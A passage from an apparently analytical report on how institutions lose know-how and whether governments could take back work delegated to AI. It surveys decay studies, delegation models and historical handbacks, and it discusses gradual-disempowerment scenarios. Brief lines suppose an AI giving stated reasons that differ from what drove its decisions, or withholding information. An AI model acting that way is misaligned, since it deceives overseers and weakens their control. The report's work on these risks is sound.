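Organisations can lose know-how in ways that individuals do not. Experienced people leave, teams that worked well together break up, and technical drawings get lost. Researchers call the result organisational forgetting, and most of what they know about its speed comes from manufacturing, where each ship or aircraft usually takes less labour than the one before. If production slows and the labour needed for each unit rises again, that suggests the factory has lost know-how.

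American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used their monthly records in 1990 to estimate how long experience lasted. They treated know-how as a stock that shrinks each month and grows with each ship:

K(now) = λ × K(last month) + ships built this month

Here λ is the share of its know-how that a yard keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, it loses none, and K is just the number of ships the yard has built. Argote and colleagues estimated λ at about 0.75, so a yard that stopped work for a year would keep 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its know-how.

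In a study published in 2000, Lanier Benkard estimated a much slower loss for a peacetime factory, with about 4% of the company's experience disappearing each month. Lockheed built 250 TriStar airliners between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. It cut production sharply and laid off workers in the mid-1970s, and the aircraft it built afterwards took more labour than earlier ones. Part of the extra labour was due to a new version of the aircraft, to which the old experience only partly applied.

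In 2007, Peter Thompson disputed the Liberty ship figure. Using better data from the wartime archives, he estimated a monthly loss of roughly 4 to 6%, close to Lockheed's.

| Estimate | Lost each month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships (Argote and colleagues, 1990) | 25% | 3% |
| TriStar (Benkard, 2000) | 4% | 61% |
| Liberty ships (Thompson, 2007) | about 4 to 6% | about 48 to 61% |

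The later figures are easier to believe. If the yards had lost a quarter of their know-how every month, they could hardly have kept improving as they did. Thompson had also shown in earlier work that much of the improvement came from new equipment and that some yards had built faster by letting quality fall. Crediting all of the improvement to experience therefore gives the wrong figure for how much know-how the yards had to lose.

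Even the lower rate would leave less than 1% after a decade (0.96¹²⁰). But neither the shipyards nor Lockheed stopped production for close to a decade. The data describe working factories with fluctuating output, so even the figures for a full year without production go beyond what was observed. A government could also slow the loss in ways that a wartime yard full of new recruits could not, for example by keeping its best people. Several researchers have nonetheless built models of AI dependence on rates like these.

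### Fogbank

Until the late 1980s, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a secret material code-named Fogbank for the W76, a US nuclear warhead carried by submarines. Around 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, decided to refurbish the W76, found that it needed more Fogbank, and tried to start making it again.

The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, reported in March 2009 that the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew the work had retired or left. The agency had foreseen the problem and planned for it, but the auditors found that it had not carried out the plan effectively. Relearning the process delayed the first refurbished warheads by at least a year and added $69 million to the cost.

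According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory account published the same year, the engineers rebuilt the old process and followed it, but the product was not reliably good enough. They eventually discovered that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and that modern suppliers removed it. The workers of the 1980s had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told interviewers about it in retirement.

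Fogbank was in some ways easy to relearn. The agency had money, skilled chemists, old samples and a precise test of success, and it could keep trying until the material passed. A ministry that wanted to revive its way of settling planning disputes would have no sample to compare the results with, and the people and laws involved would have changed. But while a warhead has to match its design, the ministry could use any new procedure that worked.

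### From single tasks to whole careers

Each of these measurements concerns one task or one product, and all except those of Bahrick's Spanish students and Fogbank cover only months or a few years. Nobody has measured how a court system or a finance ministry loses its skills when a machine does all of its work for a generation. We cannot estimate this simply by adding up the rates for single tasks, because officials depend on each other. For example, tax inspectors who recover their skills in six months will still collect little if the judges who hear appeals need five years to recover theirs.

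Over such a long period, retirement would matter more than forgetting. Suppose that officials work for 40 years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that AI takes over their work completely, so that nobody new learns it. Ignoring anyone who leaves early, the share of the original staff still of working age after t years is

1 − t ÷ 40

Ten years after the work stops, three-quarters of the people who did it are left, and they could probably relearn much of the job. After 30 years only a quarter are left, and none of them had more than ten years of practice when the work stopped, because everyone more senior has retired. After 40 years, the rest have retired too.

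By then a government would be training beginners, and the best guide to how long that takes is how long it originally took to train officials. In the Indian Civil Service it took decades, even though recruits had experienced colleagues to learn from.

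## Mathematical models of a point of no return

A government might need decades to train a new generation of officials, but it would eventually have them if it persisted. Several researchers have asked whether heavy delegation to AI could make even this slow recovery impossible. They wrote equations in which people lose skills they do not use and delegate more as their skills decline, then looked for a point beyond which nobody could reverse the process. The equations are too rough to forecast when that might happen, but they show which assumptions make the loss permanent.

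### Two equations for capability and delegation

Three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea published one of the most explicit models in 2026. It follows two quantities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Human capability, H, is the share of full competence that people have, and delegation, D, is the share of tasks they give to AI. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

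The first part is learning, which happens at a basic rate α. People learn only from tasks they do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster when they have more skill to build on (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε is the ability to learn that remains when capability is gone, for example through schools and written records. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a basic rate β and speeds up as people delegate more.

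If everyone delegates equally, delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

Here K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H, γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between K and H, and δ is the pressure to do what others are doing. Without that pressure, delegation grows while the AI is better than the people and shrinks once the people are better.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the other, they delegate everything and have no capability left (H = 0, D = 1). A society's starting point determines which one it ends up in.

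The engineers also simulated 100 people who began with H near 0.8 and D near 0.1, at different values of K. Final capability dropped most steeply when K was about 0.85, and they call this value the critical threshold. They estimate K from AI's scores on standard tests. By that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 and later models reached 0.94 to 0.96, so AI has already passed the threshold.

But the 0.85 threshold depends largely on where the simulated people start, and is not built into the equations. Those who begin at 0.8 soon face an AI better than they are if K is any higher. In their own supplementary analysis, the engineers found that people who start at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 stay close to full capability even as K approaches 1. Test scores are also a poor measure of K, since a score of 0.94 on a medical exam may be well above what a practising doctor would get.

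The best-known result concerns practice. With K at 0.9, the engineers required people to do a fixed share of tasks without AI.

| Tasks done unaided | Final capability (H) |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

People required to do 20% of tasks unaided ended with 92% more capability than people with no such requirement, but they still lost most of their initial capability of about 0.8.

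The result also depends on how much of the work can be delegated to AI. If people do a fifth of all tasks themselves and delegate the rest, D is 0.8, and with the engineers' usual rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03) the capability equation settles at about 0.007. Capability probably stays higher in the simulation because only 70% of tasks there can be delegated, a limit the equations leave out. If people do a fifth of those tasks unaided, D falls to 0.56 and the equation gives about 0.26, close to the simulated figure. If a government could delegate all its work, people would have to do more than β/(α + β), or 37.5%, of it themselves to keep capability well above zero.

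### How long a handback would take

Suppose a government stops delegating and keeps D at 0. The forgetting term disappears, and the time needed to raise capability from H₀ to H₁ is

t = ln[(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) ÷ ((1 − H₁)(H₀ + ε))] ÷ [α(1 + ε)]

If ε = 0.01, the target capability is 0.8 and capability starts at zero, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.81 ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) = 405. Its logarithm is about 6.0, and dividing by 1.01α gives a recovery time of 5.9/α. Recovery takes 4.1/α from a starting capability of 0.05 and 1.4/α from 0.5.

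The engineers are far more pessimistic, concluding that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. With α = 0.05, they estimate that getting from H = 0 to H = 0.5 takes about 2,000 time units, which is 1/(αε), or 100/α. This assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the start, but in the equation learning accelerates as capability grows. Solving the equation gives about 92 time units. Elsewhere in the same paper, the engineers test different values of ε and report a recovery time of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01, which matches a recovery from H = 0.01 to 0.5.

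The claim about centuries also depends on the length of the model's time unit, which the model doesn't specify. If that unit, 1/α, were five years, reaching 80% of full capability would take about 7 years from half, 21 years from 0.05 and 30 years from nothing. Britain took about thirty years to fill half of the Indian Civil Service with Indians.

Raising ε shortens the recovery. At ε = 0.25, recovering from nothing to 0.8 takes 2.4/α instead of 5.9/α. A country that can still send its trainees abroad, as the Congo sent its medical assistants to France, has a fairly high ε. ε would be lower if every country had delegated the same work at the same time. If ε and H were both exactly zero, learning could never begin.

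The slow start is itself an assumption. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses a different rule, taken from Caosun and Aral:

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

S is a worker's skill, S̄ is the worker's maximum possible skill, u is how heavily the worker uses AI, and κ is the speed of adjustment. Once the worker stops using AI, skill rises fastest when it is lowest, because it is then furthest from S̄.

| Starting point | Time to reach 80%, Kyungpook equation | Time to reach 80%, Caosun and Aral's rule |
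|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4/α | 0.9/κ |
| 5% | 4.1/α | 1.6/κ |
| Nothing | 5.9/α | 1.6/κ |

Under Caosun and Aral's rule, losing the last of a skill barely changes how long recovery takes. That seems too optimistic for a ministry where nobody is left to teach the recruits. But no one has measured how an institution recovers from near-zero skill, so it is unclear which rule is closer to the truth.

### Why delegation would resume

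Neither learning rule makes the loss permanent as long as people keep practising, but in the Kyungpook model they may stop. Suppose a government cuts delegation to 1% when capability is zero and K is 0.9, then lets each office decide how much to delegate. With the engineers' usual values for γ and δ (0.5 each), delegation returns to half of all tasks within about nine time units, while capability is still below 0.01.

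Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, reach a similar conclusion with different equations. If the level of delegation stays fixed, skill settles at a single level wherever it started:

skill = (1 − D) ÷ (1 − D + rD)

Here r is how fast skill decays relative to how fast people learn. With r = 2, delegating 80% of the work leaves skill at 0.11, delegating half leaves it at 0.33, and delegating nothing eventually restores it to 1. There are two possible outcomes only when people adjust how much they delegate based on recent results. A better AI then makes the low-skill outcome more likely and lengthens the period when delegating seems successful.

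A handback therefore has to be a rule that officials cannot waive just because AI would do a job better. At first AI would do almost every job better, so a policy of using whichever performs best would end the handback before people had learned much. In the Kyungpook model with K at 0.9, the rule has to last about 6.7/α if human capability starts at zero, or 2.2/α if it starts at 0.5. By then people are as good as the AI, and if they still delegate very little, they have no reason to go back to delegating more.

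If K stays above 1, that moment never comes. Because H cannot exceed 1, the AI outperforms even fully trained people, and any delegation the government allows will spread. Full delegation is then the only stable state. People could still regain all their skill under the rule, but the government would have to keep it permanently, and each new government would be tempted to drop it for a cheaper and better service. Competition with other states, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to drive the initial delegation, would add to the temptation.

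Huang and Vishnoi also consider a milder measure, a penalty that people count against AI whenever they compare it with their own work. In their model, a penalty of 0.15 makes an AI with a skill of 0.9 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.6. Such a penalty could protect human skill even if the AI were perfect, but it too would have to be permanent.

### How well the model fits the evidence

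The Kyungpook engineers estimated the forgetting rate β separately for several fields with the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline) ÷ time

| Field | Decline | Period | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

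Some of these declines do not measure lost skill. The flying figure is a failure rate, which the engineers read as capability lost over 20 years, although nobody had tested the same pilots at the start. The 17% comes from the Turkish students who practised with a chatbot, and it measures what they failed to learn rather than what they forgot. For colonoscopy, the engineers attribute the whole disputed fall in the Polish clinics to AI.

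The engineers also set the learning rate α at 1 to estimate β, but used 0.05 in most of their simulations. How much practice people need depends on the balance between learning and forgetting, so the results on practice have little support when one rate is fitted and the other is chosen freely.

The engineers also fitted the model to 102 national results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because national scores usually differ much more between countries than they change over time. A model that starts from each country's first score will therefore fit closely whatever its assumptions about the internet. The pandemic and changes in schools and migration may also have affected scores. Using the internet also doesn't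 necessarily mean delegating mathematics, especially as the data end in 2022, before students had ChatGPT.

The engineers concede most of this, acknowledging that the PISA data cannot establish a cause and that existing evidence supports decay rates but not a threshold or two stable states. They propose to test whether capability drops suddenly as AI improves, and whether people regain skills more slowly after AI is gone than they lost them. Those would be good tests, but until somebody runs them the threshold remains an untested hypothesis.

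### A model in which capacity can only fall

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. Sahoo expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, to steer governments' attention towards visible crises. Experts in slow-moving risks then get reassigned to emergencies or leave, governments become less able to plan, and they hand more decisions to AI.

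In the model, C is a government's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends. With Sahoo's baseline rates, it changes each year as follows:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's model, a government that delegates everything to AI loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 3.5% left after 18 years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years. Giving people formal ways to challenge decisions delays it to about 25 years, and protecting the budgets of long-term institutions delays it to about 38 years.

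The equation has no term that could make C rise, so even if a government ends all delegation and uses its capacity every day, C only stays where it is. The model therefore assumes that any loss of capacity is permanent. Sahoo tests slower and faster rates of decline, finds a point of no return every time, and takes this as a sign of robustness, but no positive rates could have produced a recovery. Sahoo does report that a full set of institutional reforms allows capacity to recover, but that recovery must come from something outside this equation.

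According to the text, the loss of expertise would be permanent because rebuilding it would cost money also needed for crises and AI systems, so no rational institution would pay. But institutions have sometimes paid to rebuild expertise, as when AccComp retrained its accountants and the US nuclear agency relearned how to make Fogbank.

The sources for the decay rates are also doubtful. Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a paper about remembering words for seconds, as evidence that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month. The source for the loss of capability when organisations change leaders is *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*. Sahoo also cites a 1989 book for an 8% annual loss measured after Britain privatised prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

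Sahoo also treats monthly rates as annual, turning a reported loss of 10 to 15% a month into an annual rate of 0.10 to 0.15. Losing 10% every month amounts to losing 72% in a year. Correcting this would make the decline faster, so the error does not exaggerate the danger, but it leaves the 15-to-20-year timeline with no real basis.

Sahoo's historical test uses US federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper describes this as a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5%. In any case, a falling budget would show that politicians had chosen to spend less on prevention, not that they were unable to rebuild it.

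### Learning by supervising

All these models treat delegated work mainly as lost practice, but people may also learn from AI while delegating to it. When Huang and Vishnoi added this learning to their equations, skill fell less far, but the low-skill outcome remained.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) makes a stronger case by separating two skills. Someone who delegates may get worse at doing the work but better at supervising it. In Heydari's example, AI handles three stages of each case, such as a technical assessment and a compliance check, and a case succeeds only if all three are right. A specialist for each stage can review the AI's output, but the organisation has time for only one review per period. Specialists begin with a 40% chance of correcting an AI error they review. Each review has a one-in-four chance of raising that to the next level, first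 65% and then 90%, so a specialist needs eight reviews on average to reach 90%. Successful corrections usually improve the AI as well.

Each of the first reviews adds about 0.058 successful cases, less than the 0.083 deducted for doing it, but it also trains the specialist and the AI. Sending each review to the stage with the weakest AI, or to the better specialist when the AIs were tied, produced about 10% more successful cases, after deductions, than rotating between the stages.

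This is a much more hopeful picture of delegation, but the model leaves out forgetting. Once all three AIs have reached their best level, a review by a fully trained specialist adds only 0.073 cases, which is still less than the review costs, so an efficient organisation stops reviewing. If the model included forgetting, the specialists would begin to lose their skill at that point.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) gives a reason why an employer might keep people involved. In its model, workers prefer jobs that build skills they can use elsewhere, and employers with fixed pay scales can compete for them by offering such jobs. Most civil services have fixed pay scales, so this could apply to them. But this incentive favours workers who are already skilled, whereas an employer who only wants a fallback for when AI fails would train the least skilled.

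Some evidence suggests that people do not become better at supervising AI just by using it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports declining confidence across three survey waves in checking AI's answers, even on straightforward problems. In the last wave, 59.1% of respondents felt able to verify AI's help with complex tasks. Lower confidence does not necessarily mean less skill, though, since some respondents may simply have learned how often AI is wrong.

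Heydari measures supervisory skill as the ability to correct what an AI produces. Officials would also need to be able to produce their own output to take all the work back. Supervisory skill alone could still let them keep meaningful influence, in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, even if AI continues to do most of the work.

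## What decided recovery, and how far AI resembles a foreign administrator

In the mathematical models, a handback depends mainly on skill and practice. Real handbacks also depended on who wanted them, what the outsider had promised, and whether people agreed on who should govern afterwards.

### The cases compared

| Case | Time under the outsider or system | Trained successors | Exit condition | Who wanted the handback | Outside help | Capacity afterwards | Expertise afterwards | Legitimacy afterwards |
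|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Timor | 2½ years | Few | None, but independence agreed | Timorese leaders | UN, World Bank | Police and army failed in 2006, then recovered | Few qualified judges at first | Governments change by election |
| Kosovo | Almost 9 years | Some | Vague standards | Kosovo Albanian leaders | UN, EU, NATO | Most functions work | Courts slow but capable | Serbia and many Serbs reject the state |
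| Bosnia | 30 years, in part | Many | "5+2", unmet | Some leaders, while others fear it | EU and others | Services run, parliament stalls | Capable courts and election staff | Parties dispute the state's powers |
| India | 89 years under the Crown | Many | None | Indian parties, later Britain too | Some British officers stayed | Survived Partition | High | Elected governments |
| Congo | 52 years under Belgium | Almost none | None | Congolese parties, later Belgium too | UN troops and experts | Collapsed within two weeks | Very low for years | Army took power |
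| Washington | 6 years | Many | Budgets and borrowing, met | The city and the board's chair | Federal relief | Finances recovered | Stronger finance office | Fewer voters |
| Detroit | 5 years | Many | Balanced budgets, met | Mayor and council | Debt relief, foundations | Finances recovered | New finance staff | Fewer voters |
| Newark schools | 23 years | Many | Scores in five areas, met | Local leaders | Large private gift | Met the state's standards | Mixed results in teaching | Very few voters |
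| Puerto Rico | 10 years so far | Many | Budgets and borrowing, unmet | Elected leaders | Debt relief, federal money | Board still in control | Audited accounts often late | Not yet tested |
| Dutch and Australian welfare offices | About 6 and 4 years | Staff never left | None | Victims and politicians | Little | Fast repair in Australia, slow in the Netherlands | Probably kept | Dutch cabinet resigned |
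| AccComp | 7 years | Few | None | Managers, for other reasons | Former vendor | Errors, then recovery | Improving after 2 years | Clients lost confidence |

The length of delegation explains little by itself. Britain ruled India for longer than Belgium ruled the Congo, and New Jersey controlled Newark's schools for more than two decades, yet AccComp's accountants lost their skill in seven years. It mattered more whether local people kept doing the work. Indian officials and Newark's teachers did, whereas the Congolese had hardly ever held a senior post.

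The presence of trained successors best predicts whether services keep running in the first months, but it is a poor predictor of political outcomes. Bosnia has capable judges and election staff but still cannot settle who owns state property. Pakistan's trained officials kept the administration going and then helped push elected politicians aside.

Exit conditions affect when the outsider leaves more than they affect what happens afterward. India had none. Washington and Detroit met theirs largely through their own budgets, while Bosnia can meet its conditions only if rivals agree, and Puerto Rico only if lenders cooperate. Nearly every place had some outside help, and the Congo had a great deal, so such help hardly distinguishes the successes from the failures.

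In almost every handback that went through, someone with leverage wanted power returned. In East Timor and Kosovo, that leverage included protest and disorder. Wanting a handback was not enough without leverage, as Flint's council found.

These patterns come from about a dozen cases, and with so few it is easy to find a factor that fits the outcomes after the fact. The factors also tend to occur together. India had trained officials, an obedient army and a strong independence party, so nobody can say how it would have fared with only one of them.

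### Trusteeship in a larger sample

In *Why International Trusteeship Fails*, Lake and Fariss (2014) matched states under international trusteeship, in which outsiders exercise authority directly, with comparable states that had no trustee. They used public services to measure state capacity and found no evidence that trusteeship increased it.

Krasner and Risse (2014), in *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood*, summarise Lake and Fariss's reasons why trusteeship can fail. A trustee upsets the local balance of power, may not get enough money for long enough, and holds a UN mandate that local people may not regard as legitimate. Even an efficient trustee can cause trouble, because the government that takes over may look worse by comparison. This problem could be severe after AI, since citizens would compare a new and inexperienced office with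 a service that answered them at once.

Matching reduces the selection problem without removing it. Trustees go to weak states, and researchers can match states only on the weaknesses they can measure:

measured difference = effect of trusteeship + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose that trusteeship raises a state's score for services by 5 points, but that the states that get trustees would otherwise have scored 5 points below their matches, perhaps because militias had burned their records. The measured difference would then be zero, despite the real benefit. If trustees avoided the most hopeless places, the comparison could instead hide real harm.

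Lake and Fariss found no relationship between trusteeship and services, so they also found no sign that outside rule stunts a state. That is mildly reassuring for recovery, although a small effect in either direction would be hard to detect with so few trusteeships.

Di Salvatore and Ruggeri's *UN Peace Operations Withdrawals and State Capacity* followed countries through civil war, a UN mission and its withdrawal, with measurements up to five years before and five years after. It covered at most 16 missions. On average, infant mortality fell and political institutions became more democratic, and both trends seemed to last after the UN left. The results for economic growth and control of territory were less clear. The study had no comparison group, and infant mortality has been falling across the developing world anyway. Countries may well have improved after the UN left, but no more than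 similar countries did, as Lake and Fariss found.

Researchers do not agree on what success is. Caplan (2020), in *Assessing the (Post-Exit) Legacies of Peacekeeping Operations*, notes that the former deputy head of the UN mission in East Timor called it an undeniable success, while Jarat Chopra, the head of its district office who had resigned in protest, wrote of a failed state. Caplan proposes comparing regions that hosted peacekeepers with similar regions of the same country that did not, and surveying residents for several years after the troops leave.

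Other research suggests that the outsider's motives matter. *Militarized state-building interventions and the survival of fragile states* (Matush and Lake, 2025) examines every such intervention by great powers and international organisations in failed states between 1956 and 2006. On average, the interventions had no significant effect on whether the state survived, but the state was more likely to fail again where the intervener had pulled its policy towards the intervener's own preferences. Matush and Lake argue that an outsider who wants an unpopular policy has to support an unpopular leader. A company that supplied a government's AI and shaped its policies to suit itself might leave a similar weakness, though nobody has tested this.

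Consent seems to help. Krasner and Risse contrast trusteeship with agreements in which a government chooses to delegate a task. In 2003, for example, the Solomon Islands handed policing to a mission led by Australia and New Zealand. Krasner and Risse cite the political scientist Aila Matanock's finding that UN missions with the host country's consent significantly reduced violence. Selection is a problem here too, because a government that can negotiate an agreement is probably in better shape than one that cannot. Consent also doesn't guarantee that a government can manage without outside help after it takes the work back. The mission left in 2017, and the government asked Australian police to return during riots in 2021.

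Delegation to AI would usually begin with consent, which is an advantage over conquest or a UN mandate. But a parliament that agreed to it in 2030 could not consent on behalf of people living under it in 2070.

A state that delegated to AI might also have more capacity to draw on. *Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* argues that foreign state-builders have depended heavily on the capacity a society already had, which is why they succeeded in Germany and Japan and failed in many poorer countries. A rich state with a working civil service would start closer to Germany or Japan. But West Germans and Japanese were governing themselves again within seven years of the Second World War, while many of their experienced officials were still of working age. After forty years of AI government, hardly any officials who had governed before it would still be of working age.

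### Cost and the wish to leave

Most modern foreign administrators want to leave, and *Neotrusteeship and the Problem of Weak States* (Fearon and Laitin, 2004) contrasts them with classical imperialists on this point. Voters in rich countries will accept few casualties and little expense to govern places they know little about, so politicians start discussing an exit almost as soon as the troops arrive.

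According to *Stabilization Lessons from the British Empire* (2022), late nineteenth-century colonisers set up stable regimes at negligible cost to taxpayers at home. Those taxpayers therefore had little reason to press for an end to colonial rule, and many of the colonies lasted for decades.

AI would probably be closer to the colony than to the UN mission. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to cost less than human officials in the long run, and no foreign electorate would be pressing for its withdrawal. Its supplier would earn money for as long as it stayed in use. But the government would be the customer, and could cancel the contract without persuading a foreign parliament or the Security Council, provided it still had someone to do the work.

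Local leaders may not want to end their dependence on a foreign power. Fearon and Laitin describe how, if a politician whom foreign troops keep in power builds a capable local army, the troops may leave and the army may help a rival. The American envoy Zalmay Khalilzad called the result "security welfare states". A minister with a cheap and obedient AI administration would have a similar reason to avoid training thousands of officials who might resist orders.

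Fearon and Laitin propose that the recovering state gradually take over the cost of the mission, so that its leaders have a reason to manage without it. That remedy works only if the outsider is expensive. A government would already be paying for its AI, and if the price were low, the government would have little financial reason to stop using it.

### Skills within human reach

An Indian replacing a British district officer had to learn a job that a person was already doing. But an AI might do the job better than any person could, and the job might change to suit the AI. Robodebt had already raised the number of notices far beyond what officials could have checked by hand. If an AI had spent decades applying rules with thousands of exceptions, the government would have to simplify the rules before people could apply them.

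To recover, people would only have to govern tolerably well, which is a much lower standard than matching the best available AI. Human officials ran governments before AI existed, and citizens might accept slower and rougher work in return for more control.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, helps identify the skills a society most needs to keep. Yao imagines an AI that does every task perfectly but has no right to decide which goals it serves. People would still need to set those goals, give reasons for decisions, challenge them, refuse or redesign the arrangement, and take part in the practices that teach them to judge. These abilities can fade while the AI's work keeps improving, because a well-written decision doesn't show whether anyone in the office could defend it. Yao's argument is conceptual, with no measurement of how fast the abilities fade. It suggests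 that a country could lose many technical skills and still take back control if enough people could argue about what the government was for.

### Dependence on the governed

Foreign administrators need local people more than their legal powers suggest. Bonacker and Brodocz (2017), in *Authority Building in International Administered Territories*, point out that international officials know little about the places they govern and rely heavily on local staff. They also need local leaders to accept their authority. A leader can cooperate at first, gain standing from it, and later turn against the mission. In the cases the paper reviews, the outsiders' authority often went unchallenged for only a short time. In Kosovo, people increasingly described the UN mission as an occupying force after 2001, although its mandate had not changed.

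Taxes create another kind of dependence. Fearon and Laitin argue that people who pay taxes have a reason to watch how the government spends them. They also doubt that outsiders can successfully leave a state that cannot tax.

AI could weaken both kinds of leverage. It could work in the local language with the full records of every ministry, so it would need fewer interpreters and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues fear a situation in which AI also produces most of the country's income, so that a tax strike by ordinary people would cost the government little.

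The governed would keep considerable leverage in the early years of delegation, when a handback would also be easiest. Data centres need electricity, maintenance and physical protection, and people would do much of that work for some time. Most governments also still depend on taxes from wages. Public acceptance may not matter to an AI system, but it would matter to the politicians who run it, at least while they had to win elections.

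### Borrowing people from elsewhere

Nearly every new government in these cases borrowed skilled people. East Timor used foreign judges, for example, and British officials stayed on in Botswana. So if one country fails to take governance back from AI, the failure is less dangerous if its neighbours still know how to govern.

If every country delegated the same work in the same years, that reserve would shrink everywhere. A finance ministry in trouble could not borrow experienced tax officials from abroad, because they would have stopped practising too. Students could not learn abroad from people who did the job every day. Voters would have no human-run government to compare with their own, so they might not notice what they had lost.

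The competition between states that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes this more likely, but the pressure probably varies across government. Military planning is directly competitive, whereas a neighbour gains little if a country's family courts run slowly. Some human expertise could survive in the less competitive parts of government, though it might not be the expertise a failing ministry needs.

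### Where AI would be easier to replace

AI has some advantages over a departing colonial official. It can record every case it handles, with the evidence it used and the rule it applied. The makers of Fogbank could not write down an impurity they did not know about, but a complete record of inputs and results might let later investigators find one. But an AI's stated reason for a decision may not be what produced it, and the Dutch files show how hard it is to work out afterwards what the right decision would have been.

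AI could also teach, without the language barrier that held back the UN's trainees in East Timor. It could tutor every recruit in the country at once, in Tetum or Portuguese, using thousands of real cases with the names removed. It would have no career to protect and no reason to withhold information, unless its developers had given it one. The Turkish experiment with mathematics students suggests that such a tutor would have to make recruits work out the answers themselves. Recruits would still need practice on live cases, because decisions in a simulation don't have real consequences, such as a taxpayer's appeal to a court.

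A third advantage is that a government can withdraw AI gradually. The Belgians who ran most of the Congo's administration fled within days. An AI could stop inspecting schools and keep paying pensions for another ten years. Officials could decide a tenth of the cases, then a third, and compare their results with the AI's. Newark's schools also returned to local control in stages. The risk, as in Bosnia, is that officials might never learn to settle things themselves if the AI remained ready to take over whenever they disagreed or fell behind.

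People could also keep weaker tools. AccComp's accountants went back to spreadsheets, which was far easier than going back to paper ledgers would have been. A tax office could keep a search engine, a calculator and a modest AI that checked forms for missing entries, while people made the decisions. Returning control to people would then be much less daunting, because the government would have to rebuild human judgement but not every clerical skill that judgement once depended on.

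These advantages are plausible but untested, and they all depend on the government wanting a handback and the AI cooperating. A colonial power could also have kept good records and trained its successors well, and Belgium had fifty-two years in the Congo to do so.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out politics. In the scenarios that Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe, each change makes the next one worse, and society slides towards disaster almost without opposition. Jedlička argues that people would notice, disagree about what was happening and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers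 AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier generations.

Resistance could also come early, because people act on what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of an AI breakthrough, possibly before the breakthrough itself. Such a break could slow or stop the technology. It could also set people who depend on the AI industry against those it has displaced.

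Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because of the EU's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and lighter American rules. If that is right, some countries would keep experienced officials long after others had lost theirs, and those others could borrow experts from abroad for longer.

On Kulveit and colleagues' account, strikes and protests lose most of their force if a state no longer needs its people's work or obedience, and good enough surveillance might break up a movement before its first large protest. Jedlička partly agrees, accepting that rulers may suppress unrest and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The machine-breakers themselves had little lasting effect.

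Both sides could be right about different periods. The UN gave up power in Kosovo after riots partly because it could not govern without local cooperation, and a government in the early stages of delegation would depend on cooperation in much the same way. AI can already do much office work, while police forces and armies still consist mostly of people, so many workers may lose their jobs while the state still needs human police and soldiers to control them. That order of events would support Jedlička's view. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario becomes more likely if services are so good, or payments to displaced workers so generous, that few people object until the police and the army have been automated too.

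Resistance is also different from recovery. Yao points out that refusing an AI system preserves people's agency only if they can do something afterwards. A movement strong enough to switch off an AI administration after forty years would face the same problem as the Congo in July 1960, when the administrators were gone and almost nobody left had held their posts.

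## Safeguards that keep a later handback possible

A government that delegates to AI would have to prepare for a handback long before anyone wants one, while it still has experienced officials who can teach others. The Congo had almost no administrators of its own in 1960 because Belgium had spent decades not promoting any. A delegating government would need to keep the legal authority to take the work back, people able to do it, the means to run services in the meantime, and citizens who accept human decisions. No government has tried a full set of these safeguards, so the evidence comes mostly from armies, airlines, banks and elections, where people have long worried about losing control of something they depend on.

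### Mandates that expire

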